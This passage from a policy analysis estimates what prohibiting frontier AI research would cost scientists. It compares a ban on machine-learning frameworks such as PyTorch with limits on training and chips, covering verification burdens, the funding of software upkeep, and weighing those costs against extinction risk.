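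The burden of a licence also depends on its conditions. Scher lists 28 ways to verify that nobody is doing banned AI research, but does not decide which research to ban. For organisations whose lawful work resembles the banned kind, his options include full-time outside auditors, AI tools that screen all code, monitoring software on staff computers, and official review of research plans and papers before publication. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. But a plant has a large budget and changes slowly, while a university group of five people may try a new network design every week. If each design had to wait a month for review, the group could lose far more than the 10 per cent in the middle case.

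Scher would apply these measures to organisations and people with the skills or resources to advance frontier AI, not to every user of PyTorch. They probably wouldn't affect an ordinary hospital laboratory, but they might affect ECMWF, which trains large transformers and adapts methods for splitting them across chips.

### Counting only the gain over the fallback

Treating everything that scientists do with frameworks as lost would overestimate the loss. A meteorologist without PyTorch would still have IFS, and a biologist would still have the AlphaFold database. The middle estimate for a full ban assumes that researchers keep 60 per cent of their output, or 80 per cent in weather and climate. Even this may understate how well they would adapt, because many would move to other questions and the formula gives that work no extra value.

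The research they lost might also be worth somewhat less than the number of papers suggests. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other papers, and lead to 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. In their view, AI tools mostly speed up established fields that have plenty of data. Castro-Torres and colleagues found the same concentration on a few topics, and higher retraction rates for AI papers in nearly all health fields. Retractions are too rare to change the estimate much. In dentistry, for example, the rate was 0.92 per 1,000 AI papers, compared with 0.44 for papers that used other methods. The narrower focus matters more, because if ten groups use similar networks on the same public data set, science would lose less than half of the knowledge if it lost half of their papers.

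However, a count of papers doesn't show which work has no fallback. No older program can do what AlphaFold does for a newly discovered protein, and laboratory work is far too slow and expensive to replace it. Even a small loss of papers could include the ones that mattered most to drug developers.

### Upkeep after frontier developers stop paying

Software upkeep accounts for $400 million of the $730 million middle estimate for training and chip limits. These limits would leave PyTorch legal but end the frontier training that gives Meta, Amazon and others a reason to pay for it. If nobody replaced their money, the software would stop receiving fixes and support for new chips. Scientists would then face something close to a strict version freeze, which costs $1.6 billion in the middle case. On these assumptions, each dollar spent on upkeep would prevent about four dollars of lost research.

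Governments could afford the upkeep of $40 million a year, which is just over 1 per cent of the $3.4 billion that American universities spend on AI-based research, and other countries could share the bill. Because every user benefits whether or not they pay, each government has a reason to wait for another to act. A treaty could settle the shares in advance, though CUDA would still depend on NVIDIA.

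Engineers should be easier to find than funding. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research, and a halt would leave many of them looking for other work. However, he would also want inspectors to watch these people. A team that maintains PyTorch for hospitals would consist largely of former frontier engineers writing faster training code, so it would need clear permission for that work and probably a permanent auditor.

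### Extinction risk and the choice of restriction

Supporters of a prohibition argue that costs like these are trivial next to the risk of human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the economic cost of extinction. A 10 per cent chance would then have an expected cost of $60 trillion, more than 900 times the highest estimate for a full ban, $64 billion. A ban at that cost would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.01 percentage points.

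The comparison is incomplete because the $64 billion covers only research at American universities and omits the far larger loss from giving up more capable general AI. It also depends on the risk being real and on a prohibition reducing it. Many researchers reject one or both claims. For anyone who accepts both, the loss to science is very unlikely to outweigh the case for prohibiting superintelligence.

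The argument is much weaker as a reason to choose one form of prohibition over another. If two forms give the same protection, the cheaper one is better however high the stakes are. In the middle case, a full ban costs about $5.7 billion more than training and chip limits. With extinction valued at $600 trillion, a ban would justify the extra cost if it lowered the risk by a further one in 100,000. But an advocate would first have to show that banning frameworks lowers the risk at all, since a developer willing to break a treaty could use an old copy of PyTorch. A ban could raise the risk if it turned scientists and hospitals against the treaty and fewer countries joined.

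Limits on training and chips would still miss some algorithmic research. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the number MIRI would allow in an unmonitored cluster. This supports MIRI's case for restricting some research as well as chips. It gives less support to restricting the frameworks, since inspectors would have to find the person or the chips in either case.
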